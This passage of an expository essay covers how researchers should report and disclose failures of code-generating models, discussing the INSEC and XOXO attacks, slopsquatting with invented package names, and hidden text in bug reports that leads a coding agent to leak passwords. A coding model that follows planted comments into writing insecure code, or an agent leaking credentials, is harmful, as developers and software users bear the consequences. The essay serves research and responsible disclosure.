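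Nobody has shown how well INSEC or XOXO works on the strongest current models, and the older results are mixed. Heibel and Lowd found that models that were better at programming were also better at adding the flaws they were told to add. Under XOXO, however, larger models failed less often than smaller ones from the same family. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder failed on 76% of the HumanEval tasks it had previously solved, and the 32-billion-parameter version failed on 51%. In July 2026, Munir and colleagues saw DeepSeek-V4-Pro refuse a direct request for an insecure feature, then write it when a comment in the code asked for the same thing. This is a single example, but it suggests that a model's refusals in conversation don't reliably predict how it will respond to comments in code.

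Coding agents also change what an attacker would want. An agent that tests its own work may catch ordinary bugs like those XOXO introduces, but functional tests won't reveal a missing security check. If an agent holds a project's credentials, stealing them is quicker than planting a weakness and waiting for someone to ship it. INSEC's tasks and code are public, and each of its attacks cost only a few dollars to develop, so it would be cheap to test whether the older threat still matters with current agents.

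## How to describe a failure without misleading readers

An accurate report of a failure can still mislead readers about which models fail and how often. "Adding a comment makes code-generating models write insecure code" is a fair short summary of the INSEC experiments. But the models were from 2024 or earlier, and every security task was one where the weakness could easily occur. Someone who reads that summary today will probably apply it to their own assistant and to everything it writes.

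In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) calls statements "underclaiming" if they make the best current systems seem much less capable than they are. The paper is about natural language processing, but two of the habits it criticises matter just as much for code. Researchers cite results on old models as facts about current ones, and treat scores on inputs selected for failure as measures of ability.

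### Old results in the present tense

In 2017, Jia and Liang fooled reading-comprehension systems by automatically adding text that wouldn't fool a person. The best system they studied had an F1 score of 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the altered one. By 2019, a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69, so the weakness had shrunk but not disappeared. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman objects to presenting the old system's failure as if it were the new system's.

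To see how common the time lag was, Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed language models at NAACL 2021, a major conference in the field. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the publication of the analysis was nearly three years. The sample was small, and a similar check of another conference later that year found a lag of two years.

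A conclusion about what models fail at can become outdated in as little as two years. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Researchers could have run most BERT analyses on DeBERTa with little or no change. Bowman accepts that good analysis takes time, but a literature review that combines the latest successes with the latest published weaknesses will compare different generations of models.

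Much larger studies have since found the same problem. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to extract data from 18,574 papers that test language models on applied tasks, including coding. They measured each model's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. In early 2026, a paper's strongest model was most often GPT-4o, from 2024.

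The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers don't include the dates of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a test date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts contain conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

More rigorous studies may test even older models. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. A reader who trusts only the strongest study designs will therefore tend to learn about older models.

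Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the frontier. Such a pattern might have suggested that researchers choose weak models to make AI look bad. But an old model still makes a negative result more misleading than a positive one. A newer model can usually do what the old one could, and it may also easily do tasks that the old one failed. Developers also deliberately reproduce successes in the next generation of models, which is why Bowman proposes a special reporting rule only for failures.

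Underclaiming can also make accurate warnings less effective. Bowman argues that a company that can see its system works has little reason to trust researchers who say otherwise, and may then ignore them when they say the system is harmful. A programmer whose assistant writes good code every day might likewise dismiss a warning about missing security checks. This doesn't excuse hype, which Bowman also considers harmful.

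### Test sets made only of failures

Suppose model A solves 990 of 1,000 programming tasks and model B solves 500. A researcher publishes the ten tasks that A failed as a difficult benchmark. A scores 0% on it. If B's failures are unrelated to A's, B solves about five of the ten and looks like the better model. A would also have scored 0% on its own failures if it had originally solved 10 tasks, or 999, so the score results from how the researcher selected the tasks and contains no information about A's ability.

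Bowman points out that one could do the same to a person. Even a careful person disagrees with the majority on some language questions, and would score zero on a test set made only of those. Programming tasks with two defensible solutions, such as the "even positions" task without its examples, could have the same effect.

The example assumes that A always gives the same answer to the same task. If A has a 1% chance of failing each task, it will still fail about ten on the first run, but on a second run it will solve nearly all of those ten. Researchers should rerun the cases they selected and report the new results, because they can't tell stable weaknesses from bad luck using the first run alone.

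Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured a milder form of selection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used an algorithm to remove the questions that were easy for a chosen model, called the adversary, and tested 18 models on the rest. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would give about 33%. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full set. None scored above 45% on the questions left after filtering with one of the strongest adversaries.

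The filtering was also unfair. It lowered scores most for models built on the same pretrained model as the adversary, and the ranking of the others changed with the choice of adversary. Human annotators disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining questions. INSEC's comments similarly worked best on the model they were optimised for. A set of inputs built to defeat one code-generating model is therefore a poor way to compare that model with others.

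### How little one case says about frequency

Suppose a model writes a wrong program on 1% of tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in 300 tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

A researcher who tries 300 times will therefore almost certainly have a failure to publish, and so will one who tests a model that fails half the time. Even if a model fails only once in 1,000 tries, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 tries is 26%, and if ten teams each try 300 times, the chance that at least one of them sees a failure is 95%. Readers who see only the published program can't tell these models apart.

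Reporting the number of attempts solves much of this problem. One failure in 300 independent attempts gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 0.01% to 1.8%. That range is wide, but it rules out a model that fails half the time. If 300 attempts produce no failures, the rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% or more would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

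*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a metric called pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts succeed. If a model fails on 1% of attempts, its pass@1 is 99% but its pass^300 is only about 5%. An author who reports only one of these numbers can make the same model look excellent or terrible.

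This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each attempt. XOXO's security attacks could take thousands of queries per task, and a guided search is designed to move towards failure. The number of queries measures how much work the attack took, not how often an ordinary user would see the same failure.

### A checklist for code-generating models

Bowman proposes that anyone describing a model's failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. Reports about code-generating models also need to describe the sampling, the tools and the exact wording of the task, because the result depends on them too.

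| Item | What to report | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, how the researchers accessed it, and the test date | Treating all models sold under one name as the same |
| Settings | Full prompt, sampling settings, reasoning mode, and tools | Taking a restricted set-up for the model's full ability |
| Attempts | Number of tries and number of failures | Taking a rare failure for a typical one |
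| Selection | Whether the cases were random, typical of real use, or selected because a model failed | Taking a score on selected failures for a measure of ability |
| Unchanged input | The result on the original, with the same settings and number of tries | Blaming a change for failures that would have happened anyway |
| Human reader | Whether a competent programmer would also get it wrong | Blaming the model for an ambiguous or impossible task |
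| Newer models | Which ones the researchers tried and what happened, or that they tried none | Assuming that the failure persists |

Most of these items are easy to report, but researchers often leave them out. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) examined 286 papers from three leading software engineering conferences. About 92% named the model they used, but only 16% gave the exact version. A label like "gpt-3.5" didn't count, because it can refer to several quite different models. Even fewer papers give the dates of their tests. Among the coding papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse, 5% did, compared with 28% in medicine.

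The access channel matters because the same model can run on a chat website, through a programming interface or inside a code editor, each with its own instructions and tools. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers need the model, version and access channel to fix a flaw, but that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

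If a report doesn't identify the exact model version tested, readers may extend the result to models that nobody tested. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, call this the surrogate fallacy. It is one of nine pitfalls they looked for in 72 papers on language models and security. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. In their own experiments, using a different snapshot of the same model, or a version compressed to save memory, could significantly change the results.

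Settings can matter as much as the model, but only 21% of full-text papers on models with an optional reasoning mode report whether it was on. To show what such choices could do, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine downgrades would reduce a score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 80.8% to 9.9%. The estimate is only illustrative because six of the nine steps are interpolated from other results, and the three measured ones also involve switching to an older model.

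Recent guidelines largely agree on the basic details to report. Baltes and colleagues require the exact model version, configuration and test date in the paper itself. They also recommend repeating experiments and reporting results on both the original benchmark, which contains the unchanged inputs, and the adapted one. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), written for social scientists, has a similar list for reporting failures and adds the complete text of every prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and would make three items compulsory: the exact model version, the level of capability the paper claims to describe, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these three would take about two sentences.

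It is harder to establish whether a human would also fail. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared the perplexity of a code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with recordings of programmers' brain activity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. It rose on short code patterns known to confuse people, such as changing a variable's value in the middle of a longer calculation, and higher perplexity went with stronger signs of confusion in the programmers. The study didn't measure whether the model wrote wrong programs, so it doesn't show that people and models make the same mistakes. But it is a good reason to give the input to a programmer before describing a failure as unique to machines.

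Testing newer models requires materials that still work. Baltes and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI models and had published their code or data. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results. If a newer model isn't available or affordable, the author can at least state that the failure is untested on current models. It may well persist, but only a new test can show whether it does.

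### Rewriting a careless claim

ReCode found a 58% relative drop in one model's score when the descriptions of programming tasks changed. It would be easy to turn this into the following claim:

> Code-generating models fail more than half the time when someone rewords a request.

A version that meets the checklist is much longer:

In tests published in 2022, the 16-billion-parameter Python version of CodeGen solved 30.5% of the 164 HumanEval problems as written, and 12.8% when it had to succeed on all 50 altered descriptions of a problem. It wrote one program per description, always choosing the most probable next word. The researchers made the alterations at random and did not search for ones that would defeat CodeGen. Five people who knew Python compared a sample of the altered descriptions with the originals, but did not attempt the problems themselves. In 90% of cases, a majority judged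 the meaning exactly the same. The tests did not include any current models, which are much stronger than CodeGen.

The careless claim is wrong about both the model and the number. The 58% comes from all-or-nothing scoring and isn't the chance that a reworded request will fail. The longer version also shows a gap in the evidence, since people checked the meaning of the descriptions but not how often programmers would make mistakes.

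Six sentences are too many for an abstract, which is all that many readers will read. One sentence can still follow Bowman's rule: "CodeGen-16B, a 2022 model much weaker than current ones, solved 30.5% of problems as written and 12.8% when it had to handle 50 random alterations of each." The other details can go in the methods section.

### When a single failure is enough

How often a failure occurs sometimes doesn't matter. If a vendor says that its agent cannot edit files outside the project folder, one confirmed edit elsewhere proves the vendor wrong, and no further attempts are needed.

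A single failure can disprove a claim only if it happened under the conditions the claim covers. An edit made with the sandbox off doesn't disprove a promise about the model's behavior with it on, and a failure in last year's version doesn't disprove a promise about this year's. The model's version and settings therefore matter as much for a single case as for a large experiment.

A single case is also worth reporting if the harm is severe. In Jones and Steinhardt's test, Codex often wrote programs that would have deleted the wrong files. If a current model did this only once in 10,000 tries, anyone who gives it access to a production database would still want to know. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, and they set no minimum frequency.

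A failure can also be rare across inputs but reliable on a particular one. Suppose one prompt in 300 produces an insecure program. If that prompt does so again in 90 of 100 new runs, an attacker can rely on it, even though few ordinary users will ever type it. The prompt is of little use to an attacker if the failure never recurs. Rerunning the failing prompt takes little effort, and the result belongs in the report next to the original number of attempts.

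Bowman describes the claim that BERT-style models "may still suffer catastrophic failures" under attack as trivial, because any imperfect model fails on some input, but easy to misread. A claim that a failure is possible is worth publishing if somebody has denied it or if the harm would be serious. One confirmed case can then justify fixing the fault or withdrawing a promise that it wouldn't occur, but users still need a failure rate to know how often to expect the problem.

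## What researchers publish and what they withhold

To judge a reported failure, a reader needs the exact prompt, the settings and the number of attempts, but the same details can help somebody use the failure against a victim. Researchers don't have to publish all or nothing, because a study of a failure produces several things that they can release separately:

- the fact that the failure exists
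- an explanation of why it happens
- example inputs that show what it looks like
- optimised attack strings that work as they stand
- the search code that found those strings
- the data, such as tasks and tests
- the names and versions of the affected products

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing an original idea and publishing finished code help different people. An original idea is most useful to skilled attackers who could do the rest themselves but wouldn't have thought of it. Finished code makes more difference to less skilled attackers, since an expert could rewrite it from the paper. In general, publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it on their own.

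### What three papers released

The papers on INSEC (the hidden comments), XOXO (the renamed variables) and Codex's human-like biases all name the models they tested and explain how the failures work. They differ mainly in how they treat inputs that work:

| Item | INSEC | XOXO | Jones and Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example inputs | Dummy strings that show the general pattern | The renaming that worked on Copilot | The real prompts |
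| Optimised attack inputs | Withheld | Anyone can search for them with the public code | None, since the prompts follow simple templates |
| Search or test code | Public | Public | Public |

Jenko and colleagues told the developers of the affected models about INSEC 45 days before making any version of the paper public. They left the optimised strings out of the paper and its supplements on ethical grounds, but released their code and data so others could replicate the work. They argue that finding and publishing weaknesses in good faith makes widely used systems safer in the end. They don't report any fix in their impact statement.

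Štorek and colleagues reported their attack to GitHub before publication. It had worked on Copilot versions 1.239 to 1.243. Based on later experiments, they believe GitHub has patched Copilot against that specific attack. They acknowledge that publishing could help attackers, but give three reasons for doing so: the weakness affects many models and needs attention from the whole field, the paper suggests defences, and researchers need to understand an attack to design a defence against it.

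GitHub's fix is a good reason to print the Copilot example, which should no longer work, but a weaker reason to publish the search code, because that code can look for new renamings on any model. Štorek and colleagues say the underlying problem, that models treat equivalent code differently, isn't a specific vulnerability a vendor can patch.

Jones and Steinhardt found prompts that made Codex write programs that delete the wrong files. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, they concede that "bad actors could exploit the errors we reveal", but judge that the benefit of showing developers these problems is greater. They give the matter only two sentences, but their conclusion seems right. The prompts openly ask for a program that deletes files, so an attacker who could give Codex one of them could simply ask for a more destructive program instead. A programmer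 who wants to delete some old files would benefit a lot from knowing that Codex may get the condition wrong.

### Whether withholding the strings achieves much

New INSEC strings for OpenAI's model cost $5.80 or less per weakness, so an attacker could make them for all 16 weaknesses for less than $100. On the open models, a search took about six hours on rented graphics processors and cost between $6 and $12. The code is public, and the paper includes the algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a set of candidate strings and keeps the best ones. On one small open model, the paper's hand-designed starting points reached a vulnerability rate of about 50% without any search.

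Withholding the strings therefore protects potential victims from people who would copy a string out of a paper but wouldn't run a program for an afternoon. Such people exist, and readers lost little, since the dummy strings illustrate the method just as well. But withholding them is a small obstacle for anyone who can already tamper with a victim's requests.

Keeping the search code private would have hindered attackers more, but perhaps not by much. Researchers already used similar random searches to jailbreak chatbots, and a competent programmer could probably rebuild this one from the published algorithm. Without the code, other researchers would have had more trouble checking the results or testing a defence against new attacks. To stop capable attackers, Jenko and colleagues would have had to withhold most of the explanation too, which would have left little to publish.

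OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2019, when it delayed releasing its largest GPT-2 models because people might use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students replicated GPT-2 and released their version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the most capable attackers aren't the only ones to consider, because many others have less talent and computing power. Their argument is stronger for withholding an expensive model than for withholding an adversarial string that costs a few dollars to replace.

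### Invented package names

Deciding what to publish is harder when the dangerous detail is a fact about the model that anyone can exploit. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Code-generating models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Almost anyone can upload a package, so an attacker can publish malware under one of these invented names and wait for a model to recommend it, an attack called slopsquatting.

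*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models name packages that do not exist. Half of the prompts came from popular questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models answered in Python, and 14 of them also answered in JavaScript, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

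It isn't always possible to tell from code which packages it needs, because the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package. So Spracklen and colleagues collected names in three ways. They looked for installation commands in the output, asked the model which packages its code required, and asked it which packages the original task required. They counted a name as invented if it wasn't on the registries' lists of 10 January 2024.

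The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, didn't exist. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names. On average, the open models invented 21.7% of the packages they recommended and the commercial ones 5.2%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. All three commercial models came from OpenAI, so the comparison is weak evidence about other vendors. The percentages are shares of packages, not programs, and most of the names came from follow-up questions, since only 7% of the output contained an installation command.

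An attacker needs the model to invent the same package name again for someone else. To test whether this happens, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Of the invented names, 81% came from only one of the 16 models. Only 13% were within two characters of a real package's name, so an attacker couldn't find most of them by guessing typing errors.

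Researchers who studied package names invented by code-generating models reported their findings to several model developers, including OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. All the developers replied that they would take the research into account for future models. The researchers published their prompts, their code and two models fine-tuned to invent fewer packages. They withheld the full list of invented names and the detailed results of each test, which they share with verified researchers on request.

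They also decided not to upload harmless packages under the invented names to see who would install them. The test would have been scientifically useful, but they thought it would mislead people, waste the registries' resources and possibly break the registries' rules. The security researcher Bar Lanyado had already run such a test with one name. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, that package was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so this isn't a count of people who trusted a model, but it made the threat much harder to dismiss.

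As with INSEC, the public code lets anyone produce a new list. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, did so with the same prompts and five newer models, at an estimated cost of $1,160. An attacker interested only in DeepSeek's model would have paid about $11. But the most valuable names are the 104 that all five models invented, and finding them requires running all five, so publishing the list would save an attacker some money.

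### What happened when a list leaked

Churilov sent an earlier version of this list to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket on 29 April 2026, and planned to keep it private for a time. The next day he accidentally uploaded it to his public code repository, and an open archive saved a copy. He noticed in July and deleted the folder in August, but the list remained in the repository's history until November and is still in somebody else's public copy.

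He used the accident to test whether publishing names leads people to register them. Before checking the registries, he wrote down his method and chose a comparison group of unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. After matching the groups for frequency and length, he found that people had registered none of 87 published names and two of 101 unpublished ones. Across all the names, people had registered about 1% of each group.

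This is weak evidence that publishing such a list is safe. The study was so small that it could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to 10.5%. The leak was also obscure, with only 20 recorded downloads of the archived copy. A list on the front page of a security news site might have had a different effect. But secrecy doesn't prevent the attack either, since somebody registered one of the unpublished names and put malware there, presumably after finding the name independently.

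The current version of Churilov's paper no longer prints any invented package name that an outsider could register. Its examples come from npm's reserved sections, where only the section's owner can add packages. Readers can therefore check real failures against the registry, and an attacker gains nothing. Other researchers could do the same whenever some of their examples are harmless to repeat.

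### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security, where experts generally favour publishing a software vulnerability once the vendor has had time to fix it. Publishing works there because software is unusually easy to fix. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone.

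Their counterexample is a computer security researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Publishing such methods was normal in his field, but locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in every building that used them.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how publishing AI research helps attackers and defenders. Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or couldn't use it. It helps defenders only if they didn't already know about the problem, an effective solution exists, and they can get it to the people who need it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only the effects on security, so other benefits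 of open science could still outweigh the harm.

They also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasons this way, somebody will always publish. They suggest that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

The paper is mainly about people misusing AI, for example to fake a voice on the telephone. This is hard to defend against because people trust a familiar voice. Flaws in code-generating models are easier to fix in some ways and harder in others. A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which is even easier than sending out a patch. But the vendor may not know how to fix the flaw, and nobody can recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

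Invented packages can take a long time to fix. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned one DeepSeek model and cut its rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, a drop few vendors would accept. In Churilov's tests, the 2026 models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of packages, about the same as the best models of 2024, though the comparison is rough because the two studies extract names differently. DeepSeek's newer model did much better than its predecessors, but the leading models as a group had barely improved.

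The same failures affect several vendors. INSEC's strings partly transferred from open models to OpenAI's, and the five models that invented the same 104 names came from four companies. A researcher who tells only one vendor leaves the others' customers exposed, but telling more vendors makes a leak more likely.

A package registry can sometimes act faster than the model's developer by blocking an invented name, which protects users of every model. PyPI already blocks some names, though its security team told Churilov that 41 on his original list were still available. Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Blocking a hundred names is practical, but blocking 205,474 would hinder honest developers who want to use some of them.

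The best argument against secrecy is that users can protect themselves only from problems they know about. A programmer who has heard that models invent package names can check who made an unfamiliar package and how long it has existed before installing it. If Spracklen and colleagues had waited for vendors to solve the problem, programmers would still not know to do this. To warn users, however, researchers need to publish only the failure, its frequency and the affected models, and can withhold the list of invented names.

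### What conferences require

Conferences increasingly make researchers explain these decisions. Under a new policy, USENIX required authors who submitted to its 2025 Security Symposium to make their results available or explain why they couldn't (*Announcement and Call for Papers*, 2024). It also required them to consider the ethics of their work thoroughly, although they could depart from its detailed guidelines. Spracklen and colleagues presented their paper there and stated what they were withholding and why.

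USENIX's rules for 2026 were stricter and required every final paper to include one appendix on open science and another on ethics. The ethics appendix had to analyse how the work affects each group with a stake in it, or justify a different approach. For a study of invented packages, those groups would include programmers, model developers, the registries and anyone who uses the finished software. Authors also had to declare that their plans after publication were ethical. The chairs could reject a submission without review if its ethics statement was missing or inadequate.

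*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* gives one reason for requiring this analysis, which is that publishing security research can help attackers by revealing tools, methods or vulnerabilities. Authors also had to justify withholding their code or data, because USENIX warned that it would reject even accepted papers if they gave no satisfactory reason.

ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* for CCS 2026, another major security conference, required an open-science appendix with every paper but an ethics appendix only with papers that had potential ethical concerns. ACM CCS considers approval from a university's ethics board neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. The trend may already be reversing, as USENIX (2026) made the ethics appendix optional for its 2027 symposium, though it still strongly encourages one.

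Machine-learning papers often discuss the same issues in an impact statement. In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jenko and colleagues used theirs to explain the 45-day delay, the withheld strings and the public code. The security conferences' rules would have required much the same explanation, but they let authors decide what to withhold. An author could follow the rules by withholding the strings and publishing the code that makes new ones, without asking whether this protects anybody.

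### Choosing what to release

For a robustness test like ReCode, researchers should normally publish everything, including the altered prompts and the code. Reworded exercises can't be used to attack programmers, and other researchers need the materials to check whether the altered prompts kept their original meaning. The main reason to hold something back is that future models may train on it. Churilov reused prompts that had been public since January 2025, and suspects this could have made the newer models look better than they are. Researchers can avoid this by keeping some of the problems private for later tests.

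Users may trigger a foreseeable failure by accident, so they need to know what causes it, how often it happens and which versions it affects. Publishing realistic prompts usually adds little risk. If the failure can destroy data and the vendor could fix it quickly, the researcher should tell the vendor before publishing. Invented packages are an exception, because an attacker can exploit an ordinary mistake by the model. For these, it makes sense to publish how often models invent packages and send the names privately to the registries.

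Researchers who have a working attack should first tell every vendor whose product it works against, then publish the explanation, the results and the affected versions. They should leave out attack strings that still work, since readers rarely need them. Whether they release the code that searches for them should depend on how much time and skill it would save an attacker. INSEC's method is cheap and simple enough that releasing the code was defensible. If a search needs rare expertise or a large budget, sharing the code only with verified researchers would protect more people, though those releasing it then have to decide whom to trust.

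Delaying publication is useful only if someone acts on the weakness in the meantime. In 45 days, a vendor might add a filter or block a known string, but it probably couldn't retrain a large model and test the result. If nobody can fix the weakness soon, waiting longer mostly postpones the warning, and advice users can follow now, such as scanning generated code before they ship it, would help them more.

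## Vendors' reporting policies and legal protection for researchers

A researcher who can make a coding agent leak passwords needs to tell someone who can stop it. For ordinary software, security researchers and vendors have spent about 30 years developing coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor privately, waits for a fix and then publishes. This works well for faults in an agent's software but much less well for faults in its model, and vendors disagree about which reports on models they want.

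### From private report to publication

Suppose a coding agent should ask its user before running any command, and a researcher finds one command that it runs without asking. Coordinated disclosure then goes as follows:

1. The researcher sends the vendor a private report with instructions for reproducing the fault.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and tries to reproduce the fault. Anthropic, for example, promises an acknowledgement within three business days.
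3. The vendor writes a fix and sends it to users.
4. An organisation authorised to issue CVE identifiers gives the vulnerability a number.
5. The vendor publishes a warning, and the researcher publishes the details.

The number lets other people find out whether the problem affects them. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), a full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database identifies the product and the type of weakness (its CWE) and gives a severity score. All five steps work in this example because the agent either asks or doesn't.

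### Why models strain the procedure

Suppose that hidden text in a bug report gets a coding agent to send a password to a stranger on 20% of attempts. An engineer at the vendor who tries the attack five times has a 33% chance of never seeing it work, and may close the researcher's report as impossible to reproduce. If the vendor later releases a fix that does nothing, there is an 11% chance that ten test runs will all look harmless.

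Vendors also expect models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues compare this with a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy way past the filter is valuable. By the same logic, a report of one insecure function from a code-generating model is much less useful than a report of a comment that reliably makes the model write insecure functions.

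Repairing a model may require retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. A filter is quicker to add, but may catch only the wording in the report. Many models run on the vendor's servers, where users can't easily tell which version they are using. Once the vendor changes the model, outsiders can't reproduce the original failure. CVE identifiers for such services are also rare.

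Several vendors may share a flaw. The INSEC comments, for example, worked on both open and commercial models. Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI survey found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks researchers to report such a flaw separately to each affected company. Those companies may need different amounts of time to respond, and publishing when the first one is ready could expose the others' customers.

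There is no agreed standard for what counts as a fix. Suppose retraining cuts the success rate of the password attack from 20% to 2%. The vendor could reasonably close the report after a tenfold reduction. The researcher could also reasonably say that the attack still works, since someone who plants the text in 100 public projects can expect two successes.

### What 264 AI vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) is the largest study of these policies. It covers 264 companies with substantial AI products, including code assistants, identified from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. Of these, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. About 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, 16% had a policy for accepting reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than a contact address.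 Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

Model providers did better than the average. About half mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms.

Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies explicitly accepted or rejected particular kinds of AI report:

| Kind of report | Accepted | Rejected | Share accepted |
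|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a system's security, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are easy to misread because they exclude policies that don't mention the subject. The 80% for adversarial examples represents four of five policy mentions, so one company changing its position could lower it to 60%. The ten acceptances of prompt injection come from at most ten of the 264 companies, or about 4%.

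The overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage. Vendors usually accept a report that shows an attacker broke a familiar security rule, and are less willing to accept one that shows only that the model said something wrong. Eight vendors rejected some AI issues because the reports did not demonstrate a security effect, and seven did so because they considered the behaviour expected. A researcher who has used prompt injection to read someone's private files should therefore begin the report with the access to those files.

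Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors proactive because they say how to report AI problems. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what qualifies. Another 29 only add AI products or weaknesses to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub at the time, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.

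The 115 silent vendors accept vulnerability reports but don't mention AI. They may still act on reports about it. The maker of the code editor Cursor, for example, was in this group and had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. The other 103 vendors are called restrictive, but only seven of them explicitly reject AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many may be young firms that haven't set one up. The totals are also slightly inconsistent, because the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that reject AI reports add up to 53, while only 48 vendors are said to mention AI in their policies.

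Vendors' reporting policies have lagged behind both research and real incidents. Researchers were asking whether machine learning could be secure in 2006, and public incident records go back to about 2012, but the first policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's in December 2018, and it excluded AI. The first model extraction attack was published in 2016, but no vendor accepted reports of such attacks until 2023.

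For prompt injection, the study finds a much shorter lag, partly because it dates a note on it by the software company Asana to 2020. That date is doubtful because the study gives the month as both March and June, and the term "prompt injection" only came into common use in 2022. The lag also doesn't measure what vendors did privately, as Piao and colleagues acknowledge, since a company can fix a problem before adding it to its policy.

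### Reporting flaws that aren't vulnerabilities

A coding agent that deletes the wrong folder has a serious fault, but an attacker may not be able to exploit it. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose coordinated *flaw* disclosure. Vendors would have to publish a model's intent and scope, and any unexpected behaviour outside them would count as a flaw. An automated process would check reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The scope could expand to include a use the vendor hadn't listed if many people used the model that way.

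The proposal's weak point is that the vendor writes the description. A vendor could state that its model "may produce insecure code", and every insecure program would then count as expected behaviour. The panel might prevent this, but the proposal had not been tried in practice when Cattell and colleagues published it.

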